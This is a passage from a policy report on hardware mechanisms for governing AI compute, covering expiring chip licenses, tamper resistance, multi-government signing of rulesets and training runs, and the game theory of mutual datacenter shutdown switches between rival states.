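The hardware versions take so long because engineers cannot add them to a finished design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), guidance on protecting AI systems against nation-state attackers, warns that security features must be in the design before it goes to the factory. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take a further four years for enough of the world's chips to have the hardware. On that estimate, a program that began in January 2027 would take full effect between mid-2032 and early 2035.

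### When the owner is the attacker

Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders. A license has to work against the owner, who has the chip in his own building and can do what he likes with it. Ansari quotes the RAND report's warning that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". (GPU, for graphics processing unit, is the usual name for this type of chip.)

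Petrie's answer is to make the attacker bypass thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, whereas a conventional lock can be defeated by a successful attack in one place. If an attacker could bypass any single block 99.9 percent of the time, and failures were independent, the chance of getting past all 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000, with the same odds on the next chip. The attacker's real odds would be better, because a chip may still be useful with some of its parts broken. In one passage, Petrie estimates that an attacker must disable most of the blocks, not all of them.

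Redundancy does not help against a flaw that all the blocks share, so Petrie would put several independently designed types of block on each chip, including some that don't depend on the same mathematics. One type uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits that the authorizer also knows, and each monthly license must reveal 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. After about 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret. To forge a license, he would still have to guess about 25 bits, which would take up to 33 million attempts, or about a year if the block allows one per second.

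| Class of attack | Main defenses |
|---|---|
| Reusing a license | A new random number for every license; a record of used licenses |
| Exploiting a design flaw | Small circuits that outsiders can check, mathematical proofs of correctness, several independent designs |
| Computing only on parts of the chip without a lock | Blocks on every path that data can take |
| Causing errors during the license check | Many separate checks at random times; detectors that reset the allowance |
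| Altering the circuit | Security circuits placed right beside essential ones, internal duplicates, a protective enclosure |
| Tampering during design or manufacture | Audits of the design; taking apart and imaging a sample of chips |
| Stealing the signing key | Protected key storage, several signers, different keys for different batches |

Ansari sorts attackers into three levels. Commercial firms would mostly look for software flaws, an approach that signed firmware can largely block. Well-funded non-state groups could also physically attack selected chips. States have specialized laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that even they would do this to thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger from states is a hidden change during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in the production run.

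Taking apart a sample of finished chips helps detect such changes. If 1 percent of the chips had been altered, examining 300 at random would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If every chip had the same change, examining one would be enough, provided the examiners could recognize the change among 80 billion transistors. A state that designs and makes its own chips would have to let its rivals examine them this closely.

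The embedded blocks are therefore weakest in the case that matters most for an agreement between states. Petrie mainly aims to stop secret non-state projects, and resisting a state that openly tampers with its own chips is a more ambitious goal. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery from attackers who do not care whether anyone finds out. A state that wants to stay in an agreement while cheating on it is in the first group, so it may be enough that tampering leaves marks.

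The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, recommended starting with such "tamper-evident" chips and making later generations progressively harder to break into. Ansari likewise compares the realistic standard to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, which aim to detect cheating rather than make it impossible. Tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the chips, so this approach brings back inspectors and much of the political friction they cause.

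If a state expels the inspectors and starts opening its chips, marks on the casing no longer matter. Protection then depends on how long the locks hold, as it did with the warheads in Ukraine. Nobody has measured this. The circuits on the most advanced chips are too fine for most common editing tools to resolve, which is a real physical barrier, but no one has embedded a lock in an AI chip and let a national laboratory attack it.

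The work of protecting chips against physical attack is unfinished, even for chips whose owners want the protection. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked specialists from industry, government and civil society what the field needed most. A tamper-proof hardware module to guard AI models against theft came eighth in importance, and engineers still had to design and build it. The module's owner would help to defend it, but a licensed chip may have to withstand attacks by its own owner.

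### No working chip yet

As of late 2026, no AI chip with an expiring license appears to have reached the prototype stage. In April, Ansari rated hardware off-switches as technically plausible but noted that no working prototypes existed. In July, Ma and colleagues described hardware enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals, and they tested their own throttle only in a simulator. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take three months, but no manufacturer seems to have announced one. The estimate may still be sound, since nobody with access to the firmware had a strong reason to try.

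Many of the components are in everyday use. Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers, stops a machine from starting with firmware that lacks a valid signature. As CNAS noted in December 2024, hardware in Apple's iPhone blocks unauthorized apps, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its datacenters. These systems show that a chip can check a signature and act on the result. They usually protect a company's own equipment or products against outsiders and customers, and none has had to withstand a government determined to bypass the checks on its own computers.

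The most similar commercial product was Intel On Demand, which the RAND report cited as viable. Intel sold server processors in which some special-purpose circuits stayed switched off until the customer bought a license. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, customers could pay once to unlock them permanently or pay by use. On Demand came with the fourth and fifth generations of Intel's Xeon processors, but HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reported that it was missing from the Xeon 6. In November 2025 Intel archived the supporting software, apparently ending the program.

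Intel's On Demand restricted customers much less than an expiring license would. A customer who never paid still had a working processor, and one who paid once kept the feature for good. It seems to have failed commercially, because customers objected to paying again for circuits already inside the processor they had bought. The reported complaints were not about licenses that failed to work or locks that people had broken. Customers had been just as hostile to an earlier Intel scheme, which sold activation codes for extra cache on a single processor model. TechRadar concluded that buyers expect to use everything in a chip as soon as they buy it.

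An AI chip that stops altogether would burden buyers far more, so they are unlikely to adopt it voluntarily while they can get the same performance without a lock. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that manufacturers would include a lock only if a law or treaty required it. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests a commercial incentive instead, in which the United States would let manufacturers sell locked chips to customers who could not otherwise buy American chips because of export controls.

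## Training runs that need several governments' signatures

A state whose AI chips run on another state's licenses depends on that state's goodwill, and few rivals would accept that. Several proposals therefore divide the power to sign among a group of governments. A chip would accept new rules, or take part in a very large training run, only when enough of them had approved. Cryptographers worked out the mathematics for this decades ago. Deciding how many governments must agree, and what should happen if they don't, is harder, and building a chip that can detect a large training run is harder still.

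### Sharing a key

Suppose three governments want to share a signing key so that any two of them can use it but none can use it alone. Let the key be the number 7. A computer picks another number at random, say 3, and takes the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the first government the line's height at x = 1, which is 10, and gives the others the heights at x = 2 and x = 3, which are 13 and 16. Any two governments can combine their points to draw the line and follow it back to x = 0, where its height is the key. One point is not enough, because lines through it can cross x = 0 at any height. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method, called secret sharing, in 1979. Practical versions use enormous numbers and work with remainders after division, so that a single share gives no hint of the key. To require k holders to cooperate, the computer replaces the line with a curve that takes k points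 to determine.

When the holders assemble the key to sign something, the computer they use has the whole key and could keep a copy. Threshold signing avoids this by having each holder use its share to compute part of a signature. The parts combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the key. Commercial services that guard cryptocurrency keys already rely on threshold signing, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields.

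Governments could also keep separate keys and have the chip count signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025) set out the check in a few lines of code in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the engineering companion to their paper on international security. The chip computes a fingerprint of the proposed firmware and ignores signatures from anyone not on its list of approvers. It counts each approver only once and accepts the firmware once it has k valid signatures. This method records which governments approved a rule, whereas a threshold signature usually hides who took part. Proving that a government did *not* sign something is harder, because it requires evidence from every device that holds its key.

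The choice of k determines how many governments can stop a change as well as how many can make one. A group of b holders can block approval if the other n − b are fewer than k, so the smallest blocking group has n − k + 1 members. For five holders:

| Signatures required (k) | Holders who can block (n − k + 1) | Keys that can go missing before approvals stop (n − k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
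| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Aarne and Petrie say a state needs n − k votes to block new rules, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number required to pass them. This is one vote too few, because if n is 5 and k is 4, a single refusal still leaves four willing signers. States need not have equal votes. If one major state held two of the five votes, it could veto new rules alone, unlike the states with one vote.

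### The internet's root key

People have shared control of an important key in this way for years. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect its entries against forgery, and they all depend on one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps this key in special hardware at two secure sites in California and Virginia. It assigns seven outside experts to each site, and at least three of them must take part to unlock the hardware.

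ICANN's *Inside the Room* explains that staff and these experts typically hold four key ceremonies a year. They use the root key to sign a second key, which then signs the DNS data for a calendar quarter. External auditors attend, and anyone can watch online. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records that participants signed the key for October to December on August 12, 2026. The organizers had reserved the following day in case something went wrong, and even a much longer delay would not have disrupted the internet.

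Keys sometimes have to be replaced as well as guarded. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* recounts that ICANN had to retire a root key created in 2023 because the maker of the hardware that stored it was ending support. ICANN moved to another vendor, created a new key in 2024, and published the public half in January 2025. The timetable from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, scheduled the key to start signing only on October 11, 2026, because computers all over the world first had to be set up to trust it. An agreement on AI chips would require the same kind of update whenever an approver changed its key.

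The people at these DNS key ceremonies don't disagree about what they sign. They check that everyone follows the procedure, and none of them benefits if the DNS fails. The ceremonies are good evidence that people from different countries can guard a key together, but weak evidence about how governments would act when they might benefit from refusing to sign.

### Inside a FlexHEG

A signature requirement binds a state only if the device that checks the signatures is hard to bypass. The FlexHEG has two main parts: a guarantee processor that monitors the AI chip's work, and a sealed enclosure around the chip and the processor.

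Petrie and Aarne prefer to place the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip, an arrangement they call an interlock. The interlock's designers need to know little about the AI chip. A convenient place for the processor is the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. Engineers can replace the card without redesigning the AI chip, and Amazon already fits its own network cards to some Nvidia systems.

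An interlock closer to the AI chip would monitor more traffic but have to work much faster. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its own memory, compared with 128 gigabytes per second over its link to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the network traffic would take about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the memory traffic about 11 percent.

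The enclosure might contain a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power is off. If the state has promised only to report honestly, erasing the chip's secret key is a sufficient response to tampering. But if it has promised not to carry out certain computations, the AI chip must become useless before an intruder can disable the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending a destructive voltage through the chip, permanently setting thousands of tiny switches inside it, or igniting a reactive material on its surface.

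Heat makes AI chips hard to enclose securely. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and any opening that lets air or coolant through may also admit an attacker's tools. In April 2025, only four devices on the market had the highest rating under the main certification scheme for protected cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although an older IBM product had been broken. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

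The guarantee processor accepts new firmware only with the required signatures and does not return to older versions. An owner could still keep an old ruleset by never installing the new one, so Petrie and Aarne would combine signed updates with expiring chip licenses. Each license would specify the oldest firmware version that the approvers still allowed, and a chip running anything older would stop working.

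By one estimate, chips with built-in FlexHEGs would replace the older chips used for the most advanced AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work. Adding the device to existing hardware might take two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

### Who can change the rules

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, the approvers are a few major states or blocs, and the manufacturer stores their public keys in every guarantee processor. All of them must sign any change to the rules. This prevents a coalition from using the chips against one member, for instance with a rule that slows the kind of chip one country mainly uses, or one that pressures the leading AI state into sharing its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, even if the agreement formally provides for majority votes. But a veto lets the approver least worried about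 AI decide how strict the rules can become. Each additional approver makes agreement slower, though smaller states could act together as a single approver.

Each ruleset expires, perhaps after three months, and a chip locks down if it has not installed a new one by then. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly. If rulesets did not expire, a state could keep using the old rules after its rivals had installed stricter ones.

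Expiry also lets any one approver shut down the whole system. If state A refuses to sign the next ruleset, every chip under the agreement stops when the current ruleset expires, so A can demand concessions for its signature. A would have even more leverage if it had secretly bypassed the lock on its own chips, because its refusal would then stop only its rivals' chips.

Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current ruleset, so the old rules stay in force if the approvers disagree. But suppose that one signature is enough for an extension, and A, B and C have all signed stricter new rules. A can also secretly sign an extension of the old rules and install it in some of its datacenters. The chips there receive a valid signature and cannot detect that newer rules exist.

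Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this double-signing harder but hostage-taking easier. If an extension needs signatures from k of n approvers, k dishonest approvers can secretly prolong the old rules, and n − k + 1 can stop all the chips by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can prolong the rules or stop the chips. They could threaten the third with a shutdown, although their own chips would also stop. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such leverage if a group used it to demand safer AI or a fairer division of the benefits.

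Double-signing has other possible remedies. Chips could report which ruleset they are running, but a state might claim that some chips had been lost in transit and use them at a secret site. Each approver could instead keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every document and will not sign two that conflict, though nobody has worked out the details. A simpler safeguard, modelled on the DNS ceremonies, would be to take each key out of its safe only in front of the other approvers' witnesses, which would make it hard to use in secret.

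### Baseline rules and ratchets

A chip with an expired ruleset could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights because no approver can take it away. Petrie and colleagues suggest it might allow any computation on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside. It might also allow particular programs that the approvers had signed as safe, such as a widely used AI model or a common scientific simulation. Hospitals and banks could then keep working while governments argued, so a refusal to sign would be a much weaker threat.

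The baseline has to be permanent to give this protection, so if it contains a loophole, nobody can force owners to install a correction. Approving a model forever is also risky, because users may discover dangerous uses years after its release. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline ruleset would be too difficult for the first FlexHEGs.

Governments might also want limits on future rules. A principle such as "no rule may disadvantage a particular state" is hard to express in terms a chip can check, but it is easier to ensure that rules can only be loosened. Designers could do this by leaving out the expiry date, so that owners could ignore any update that gave them less freedom and install those that gave them more.

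With a ratchet, a state knows when it joins the strictest limits the chips could ever impose on it. But the first ruleset would have to be very strict, because nobody could tighten it later. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments adopting such a ruleset after a serious AI accident. New chips would block every computation above a moderate size, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Even then, better training methods could make computations below the original limit dangerous, and owners could decline updates that fixed security holes.

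States that do not want a common rulemaking body could restrict their own chips instead. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner subjects its chips to a ruleset for a fixed period and cannot cancel it. Two rivals might take turns, each committing a tenth of its chips after seeing proof that the other had done the same. If both promised to renew well before the period ended, each would learn of a missed renewal while the other's chips were still restricted. Neither would hold a key to the other's chips, but the restrictions would end with the period unless the owner renewed them.

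### What the governments are signing

Governments can use joint signatures to authorize a chip, a ruleset or an individual training run. Each use has very different hardware requirements.

| What the governments sign | What the chip has to check | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| A license for a chip | The signature and the remaining allowance | Stops one owner's chips, whatever they are computing |
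| A ruleset | The signatures, version and expiry date, and then every computation against the rules | Keeps the old rules in force, or stops everyone's chips once those rules expire |
| An individual training run | Whether a computation belongs to a large run, and whether the governments approved that run | Stops one project |

Approval of individual runs is the most precise of these because it doesn't restrict ordinary computing, but it is also the hardest to build. Training and running an AI model both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which makes them hard to tell apart. One chip among 100,000 handles only a small part of the work, so it also needs data on what the others are doing.

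Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a count of operations to the data that chips exchange. Each guarantee processor would keep a list with a separate entry for every chip whose work contributed to the data, and send the list along with the data. The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip X performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip Y, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. X then has entries of 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for Y, which add up to 3,000. If each chip kept only a single total, X would add its own 2,000 again to the 3,000 it received and get 5,000. A list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training. When the total reached the agreed limit, the chips would stop unless they had a signed permission for that run.

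A developer could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model, removing it from the system and loading it again as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processors could require an auditor's signature on all incoming data, or accept only data that had provably existed for some months. If the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the delay is three months, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need ten parts with nine waits between them, which adds 27 months (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and arrive at 30). Small amounts of data, such as users' questions, would still have to enter without delay, so the chips would also need to keep a running total of that data.

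### Splitting a run

Counting works only while the parts of a run exchange data through locked chips. Developers can instead train several smaller models separately and combine them afterwards. In a "mixture of experts", each question goes to the network that handles that kind of question best. If a developer trains the networks independently, the chips cannot directly detect that the networks belong to one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse as its parts get smaller, so lowering the limit on each run would help. They also suggest that regulators look for many similar runs happening at once.

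Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four other ways around a compute limit. A developer can train an existing model further, transfer a large model's abilities to another model, enlarge a model after training it, or use more computing power when the model answers questions. The traveling count could detect the first three if every step happened on locked chips, because the old model's history would travel with its data. It would do little about extra computing power used to answer questions.

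Another approach controls which chips may work together, which removes the need to recognize training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Text would fit through the slow connection, but the large volumes of numerical corrections that chips normally exchange during training would not. The groups could therefore serve users efficiently without joining a large training run.

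FlexHEGs could be set up so that this limit is lifted only when several governments agree. In one version of Petrie and Aarne's design, the chips that will form a cluster first declare which of them will exchange data. An outside authority then sends them an approval certificate and the public keys they need to set up encrypted links with each other. If that certificate required several governments' signatures, the owner would have all the chips but could not connect them for a training run without those governments' approval.

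Slow connections are becoming a weaker barrier, however. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training language models over the internet on computers owned by many separate participants, with a central service that checks each newcomer. Scher and Thiergart expect a state cheating on a ban to spread its training run over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. The traveling count would still work then if all the sites used locked chips, but a limit on connection speed might not.

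Inspectors could look for what the locks missed by asking a state to account for all its computing time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which chips issue certificates recording how much computation each task used. If a state has 100,000 chips and says they all ran for 30 days, it has to explain 72 million chip-hours. Certificates for only 60 million would leave 12 million unaccounted for. The method works only if inspectors know how many chips the state has.

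### Votes, vetoes and silence

The idea of signing individual runs predates the 2025 FlexHEG papers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) described a shared "start switch" for the riskiest training runs, which would let parties vote on or veto a run digitally. Chips would start the workload only after all the parties had signed it. Sastry and colleagues called the proposal speculative and thought only extreme circumstances might justify it. The switch would make it harder for one party to act recklessly, but any party with a veto could also hold back useful technology.

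Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described nearly the same mechanism as "akin to distributing a veto" but gave it a different purpose. It would be part of an agreement among the states that produce advanced chips, and it would make smuggled chips useless because nobody would approve training runs on them. Signers with a common interest in stopping smugglers have little reason to obstruct each other, but a scheme to bind the United States and China would have to work between signers who do have reason to.

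Governments can obstruct each other more easily when they approve individual runs than when they approve rulesets. A ruleset normally applies to everyone, so a government that blocks or tightens it bears some of the burden itself. A government that votes on a rival's training run can delay that run alone and give a safety concern as the reason. The government also needs to know enough about the run to judge it, while the developer wants to keep its methods secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest using mathematical proofs that show a run meets certain conditions without revealing anything else. A FlexHEG could issue similar certificates, but only for conditions that a chip can measure, and chips cannot yet measure whether a run is safe.

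Ansari rates multiparty control as speculative. He found no prototype, and he lists basic questions that its proponents have left open, including who looks after the keys. If every government must sign, a thief who steals one key can't approve anything, but losing a key blocks all approvals, including approval of the update that would replace it. Each government could reduce the risk of losing its key by dividing it among several officials and keeping protected backups. The governments would also have to agree on who inherits a key if a government falls or a state breaks up.

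A few days' wait for approval would matter little to a project that has spent months preparing. But large runs often stop and restart when hardware fails, so a signature would have to cover the whole run, including restarts, and the chips would have to confirm that the restarted computation was still the approved one.

It is also unclear what should happen when a government does not answer. A chip could not safely treat silence as consent after, say, 30 days, because its owner could intercept another government's objection, just as it could a shutdown command, and wait for the deadline to pass. The chip therefore has to treat silence as refusal, so an approver in the middle of a coup or a cyberattack would block new runs everywhere. Requiring only four of five signatures would tolerate one silent government, but it would also let the other four overrule a government that objected, because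 the chip would receive four signatures in either case.

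## Shutdown powers that rival states hold over each other's datacenters

If AI chips need a rival government's signature to run, that government can switch them off by refusing to sign. In most designs for shared control this is an unwelcome side effect, but Aarne and Petrie also consider making it the purpose. In the simplest form of their mutual veto, each bloc of states could disable much of the other's AI compute by withholding operating licenses. They don't expect either bloc to do this regularly. The power would mainly help the bloc that is behind in AI, which could use it to press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

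A lagging state has reason to demand the power to shut down the leader's datacenters early, while it still has military and economic leverage. If it waits until the leader's AI has produced unforeseen weapons, it may be too weak to insist. The leader would much rather promise only to respect other states' sovereignty and keep the economic gains of its lead.

A state can also use this power more modestly, against a rival that falsely reports chips as lost and runs them at a secret site. If the state can refuse licenses for those particular chips, they will stop running too.

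### Who can switch off whom

If two rival states must both sign every license for either state's chips, each can stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, neither would have this power, because each could sign its own licenses. Aarne and Petrie suggest the one-signature rule as a protection against abuse. If any of several major states can license a device, it stops only when all of them refuse. Members of the group could therefore keep their own chips running, but a small country outside it could still lose its chips if every member refused to sign.

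| Blocs that can sign | Signatures each license needs | What stops B's chips against B's will |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | Nothing |
| A and B | 2 | A refuses |
| A, B and C | 1 | Nothing |
| A, B and C | 2 | A and C both refuse |
| A, B and C | 3 | A or C refuses |

If two of three blocs must sign a shutdown, A has to persuade C before it can shut down B's datacenters, so A cannot easily use the switch in a dispute that involves only B. This only helps if C is fairly neutral. If C always sides with A, B is as exposed as if A could act alone, and if C always sides with B, the switch is useless to A.

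Licenses for individual devices are also easier to use against a rival than a shared ruleset, because everyone's chips stop when a shared ruleset expires. With individual licenses, state A can refuse to license state B's chips and keep running its own until B retaliates.

The rivals would also have to agree on who builds the switch. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. They advise against this for the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other bloc's chips. Another option is to fit two processors, one from each bloc, and have the device lock whenever their outputs differ, so that neither bloc could secretly unlock its own chips. However, this might let a bloc stop the other's chips regardless of the signing rule,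 if it could make its own processor give a wrong answer on command.

### Sabotage without consent

States can already attack each other's datacenters without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that if a state races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals have reason to disable the project. The state may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and they are in danger even if it loses control. A state that expects its rivals to disable the project has less reason to start it.

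The possible attacks escalate from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to missile strikes on datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain this escalation to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack on an AI project for the start of a general war. They also recommend building large datacenters far from cities and sparing those that provide everyday AI services. The "joint off-switches" they mention are close to the mutual veto, which Aarne and Petrie describe as a "less explosive" variant of MAIM.

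An agreed switch leaves the chips intact, so A can sign new licenses the next day if the crisis passes. It also leaves little doubt about who acted, whereas an operator whose cooling system fails may not know whether a rival, an employee or a faulty pump caused it. But sabotage needs no new chips or permission, and it would remain available against a state that had agreed to a switch and then found a way around it.

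Critics have questioned the premise of MAIM. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of estimates of the risk of preventive conflict, and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Patell and Guest themselves doubt that a state could gain a decisive advantage, partly because it would have to reduce the harm from its rivals' retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear. A lagging state that still trusts its nuclear deterrent has much less reason to risk a war over a datacenter.

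Another objection is that an attack has to come before the project succeeds, but outsiders may not be able to tell when success is near, especially if the progress comes from better training methods or from work spread over many sites. Sabotage may also delay the project by only some months, because the researchers and their knowledge survive. And even if the threat kept both sides' models equally capable, one side could gain an advantage by using its models more aggressively in industry and weapons development.

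Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so it is more useful to ask how to make those threats less dangerous. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja assume rivals will distrust each other and don't consider that a state could build trust by showing restraint.

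If states are going to threaten sabotage anyway, the doubts about what an attacker can see are a reason to prefer an agreed switch with an agreed trigger, because a mistaken shutdown can be reversed, unlike a mistaken missile strike. Otherwise, a mutual switch would give each side a new means of attack to remove a danger that was already small.

### Penalties that trigger themselves

Patell and Guest propose a related device, automatic degradation, in which nobody has to decide to impose the penalty. The United States would arrange for some of its own important assets to lock or deteriorate if there were credible evidence that it had carried out a first strike, a surprise attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The assets might be AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Their simplest example is a kill switch on the power supply of crucial military datacenters. They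 note that hackers such as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that has broken into American infrastructure, may already hold a crude manual version of such a switch.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for these shutdown powers. Any party to it could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but could not use its veto to block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China rejected them as invalid. The sanctions were designed to return automatically, but they still depended on governments to apply them, whereas a lock built into a datacenter would not.

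B does not hold this switch, so it cannot use the switch for blackmail unless it can fake the evidence that triggers it. Forging a digitally signed message is hard, but creating a false radar or seismic signal may be easier. The heavier the penalty, the surer the United States would have to be that nobody could fake the evidence, so a penalty large enough to deter may be too large to accept. A temporary lock or an override would limit the damage from faked evidence, but a state strong enough to carry out a first strike might also be able to force the others to use the override in its favor.

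The United States could also build new AI systems or weapons without the lock. Patell and Guest suggest that detecting such work could trigger the penalty, though they consider this even more speculative than the rest. The same design could be used to punish a breach of another promise, such as a cap on training.

### A crisis between two states with switches

Suppose that A's and B's AI chips run on one-week licenses that both states must sign, and that a territorial dispute is turning into a war scare. Their armed forces use the chips to analyze intelligence, plan supplies and defend computer networks. A's leaders think B may refuse to sign the next licenses just before it attacks, and they wonder whether to refuse first.

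If A stops signing for B's datacenters, B will almost certainly stop signing for A's. A can't prevent this, because B doesn't need a working datacenter to stop signing. A surprise nuclear attack, by contrast, might destroy the missiles that the victim would use to retaliate.

A therefore gains only a head start, which lasts from when B's licenses run out until A's do. If A's chips received week-long licenses on Monday and B's run out on Tuesday, A can refuse to renew B's and compute alone for six days. If all the licenses run out at the same time, A gets almost no head start. Shorter licenses also help, since a twelve-hour license limits the head start to twelve hours. Petrie's design weakens this protection, because a state could leave some of its chips idle before the crisis and save their allowance for after the cutoff.

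Let L be A's loss if B switches off A's chips first, and F its loss if A moves first and B retaliates. Let p be the chance, in A's eyes, that B will move first if A waits. If the crisis otherwise passes without harm, waiting costs A an average of pL, while moving first costs F for certain. A does better to move first when

p > F/L.

If L is 100 and the licenses expire together, F might be 95, so A would have to be more than 95 percent sure of B's plans before it moved. A head start that halves the damage lowers the threshold to 50 percent. If A has secretly bypassed the locks on many of its chips, F might be only 10, and A would need to be only slightly more than 10 percent sure. F also falls when war looks likely, because B's loss of its chips then becomes a military gain for A.

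B makes the same calculation, and each side knows that the other is making it. A's fear gives B a reason to move early, which increases A's fear. This spiral can hardly start at a threshold of 95 percent, but at 10 percent it could lead two governments that both want peace to shut down each other's datacenters. If B's generals suddenly lost their AI systems, they might take the shutdown for the start of a war and respond with weapons.

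Mutual shutdown is thus most stable when neither side can profit from moving first, but when retaliation is certain, a threat to use shutdown as a punishment is hard to believe. If A exceeded a training limit by a tenth, B would not sacrifice all its own computing to punish it. B might instead refuse licenses for a tenth of A's chips and expect A to do the same. This smaller penalty may deter small breaches better than a full shutdown because B would be willing to impose it.

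### Blackmail and dependence

State A could withhold its signature because state B had broken the training cap, or because B would not lower a tariff, and B's chips would shut down either way. Suppose A would lose 10 from a complete shutdown and B would lose 100, because B's economy relies far more on AI. Even if B is certain to retaliate, A could demand almost any concession that B values at less than 100, provided B believes A would accept a loss of 10 to carry out its threat. Aarne and Petrie want lagging states to have this leverage, but for a different purpose. The state furthest ahead in AI is the most vulnerable to it, and no agreement is worth much without that state's consent.

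If hospitals and power grids run on the licensed chips, every threat to shut them down becomes larger. This helps a blackmailer most, especially against a government that must answer to voters for deaths and blackouts. But the switch may become less credible as a deterrent, because B might treat a cutoff as an attack on its civilians and respond with force.

This kind of dependence can also make moving first more tempting. The side that moves first chooses the date, so it can switch its hospitals to backup systems beforehand. Suppose a shutdown of civilian services adds 400 to A's loss if A is unprepared but only 100 if it has prepared. L rises from 100 to 500 and F from 95 to 195, so the threshold falls from 95 percent to 39 percent. Even harmless precautions become alarming, because if B sees A's hospitals switching to backup computers, it may conclude that A is about to refuse its licenses.

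Permanent backups on both sides would reduce this danger, because neither state would need to make visible preparations in a crisis. A baseline ruleset that always permits small clusters and certain approved programs would provide some of the same protection.

### Limiting the switch to research chips

The two sides could apply the switch only to clusters used for training and experiments, and exempt those that serve customers. A state that lost its research chips for a month would fall perhaps a month behind in AI research, while its hospitals, banks and armed forces kept working. Stopping a rival's research would give little advantage in a war that may be over in weeks, so most of the military reason to use the switch first would disappear. Losing research chips would also be a fitting penalty for breaking a promise about training, and it would be mild enough that a rival might impose it.

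Keeping research on the research chips is difficult because the same types of chip can do both kinds of work. B could respond to a cutoff by moving its training runs to the clusters that serve customers. Dividing those clusters into small groups of chips with slow outside connections would make this harder, though training over slow connections is improving. Much AI research also consists of running models instead of training them. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces huge numbers of trial answers and learns from the ones that score well. From outside, producing those answers can look much like answering customers' questions.

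Aarne and Petrie describe a narrower veto that would cover only new kinds of frontier training runs or large increases in the use of existing models. It would spare ordinary computing more reliably than a veto over a list of research clusters, but they consider it difficult to implement for the same reasons that individual training runs are hard to approve. A list is cruder but could be put in place sooner, if inspectors can check that the unlisted clusters really serve customers.

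### Shutdown powers inside one country

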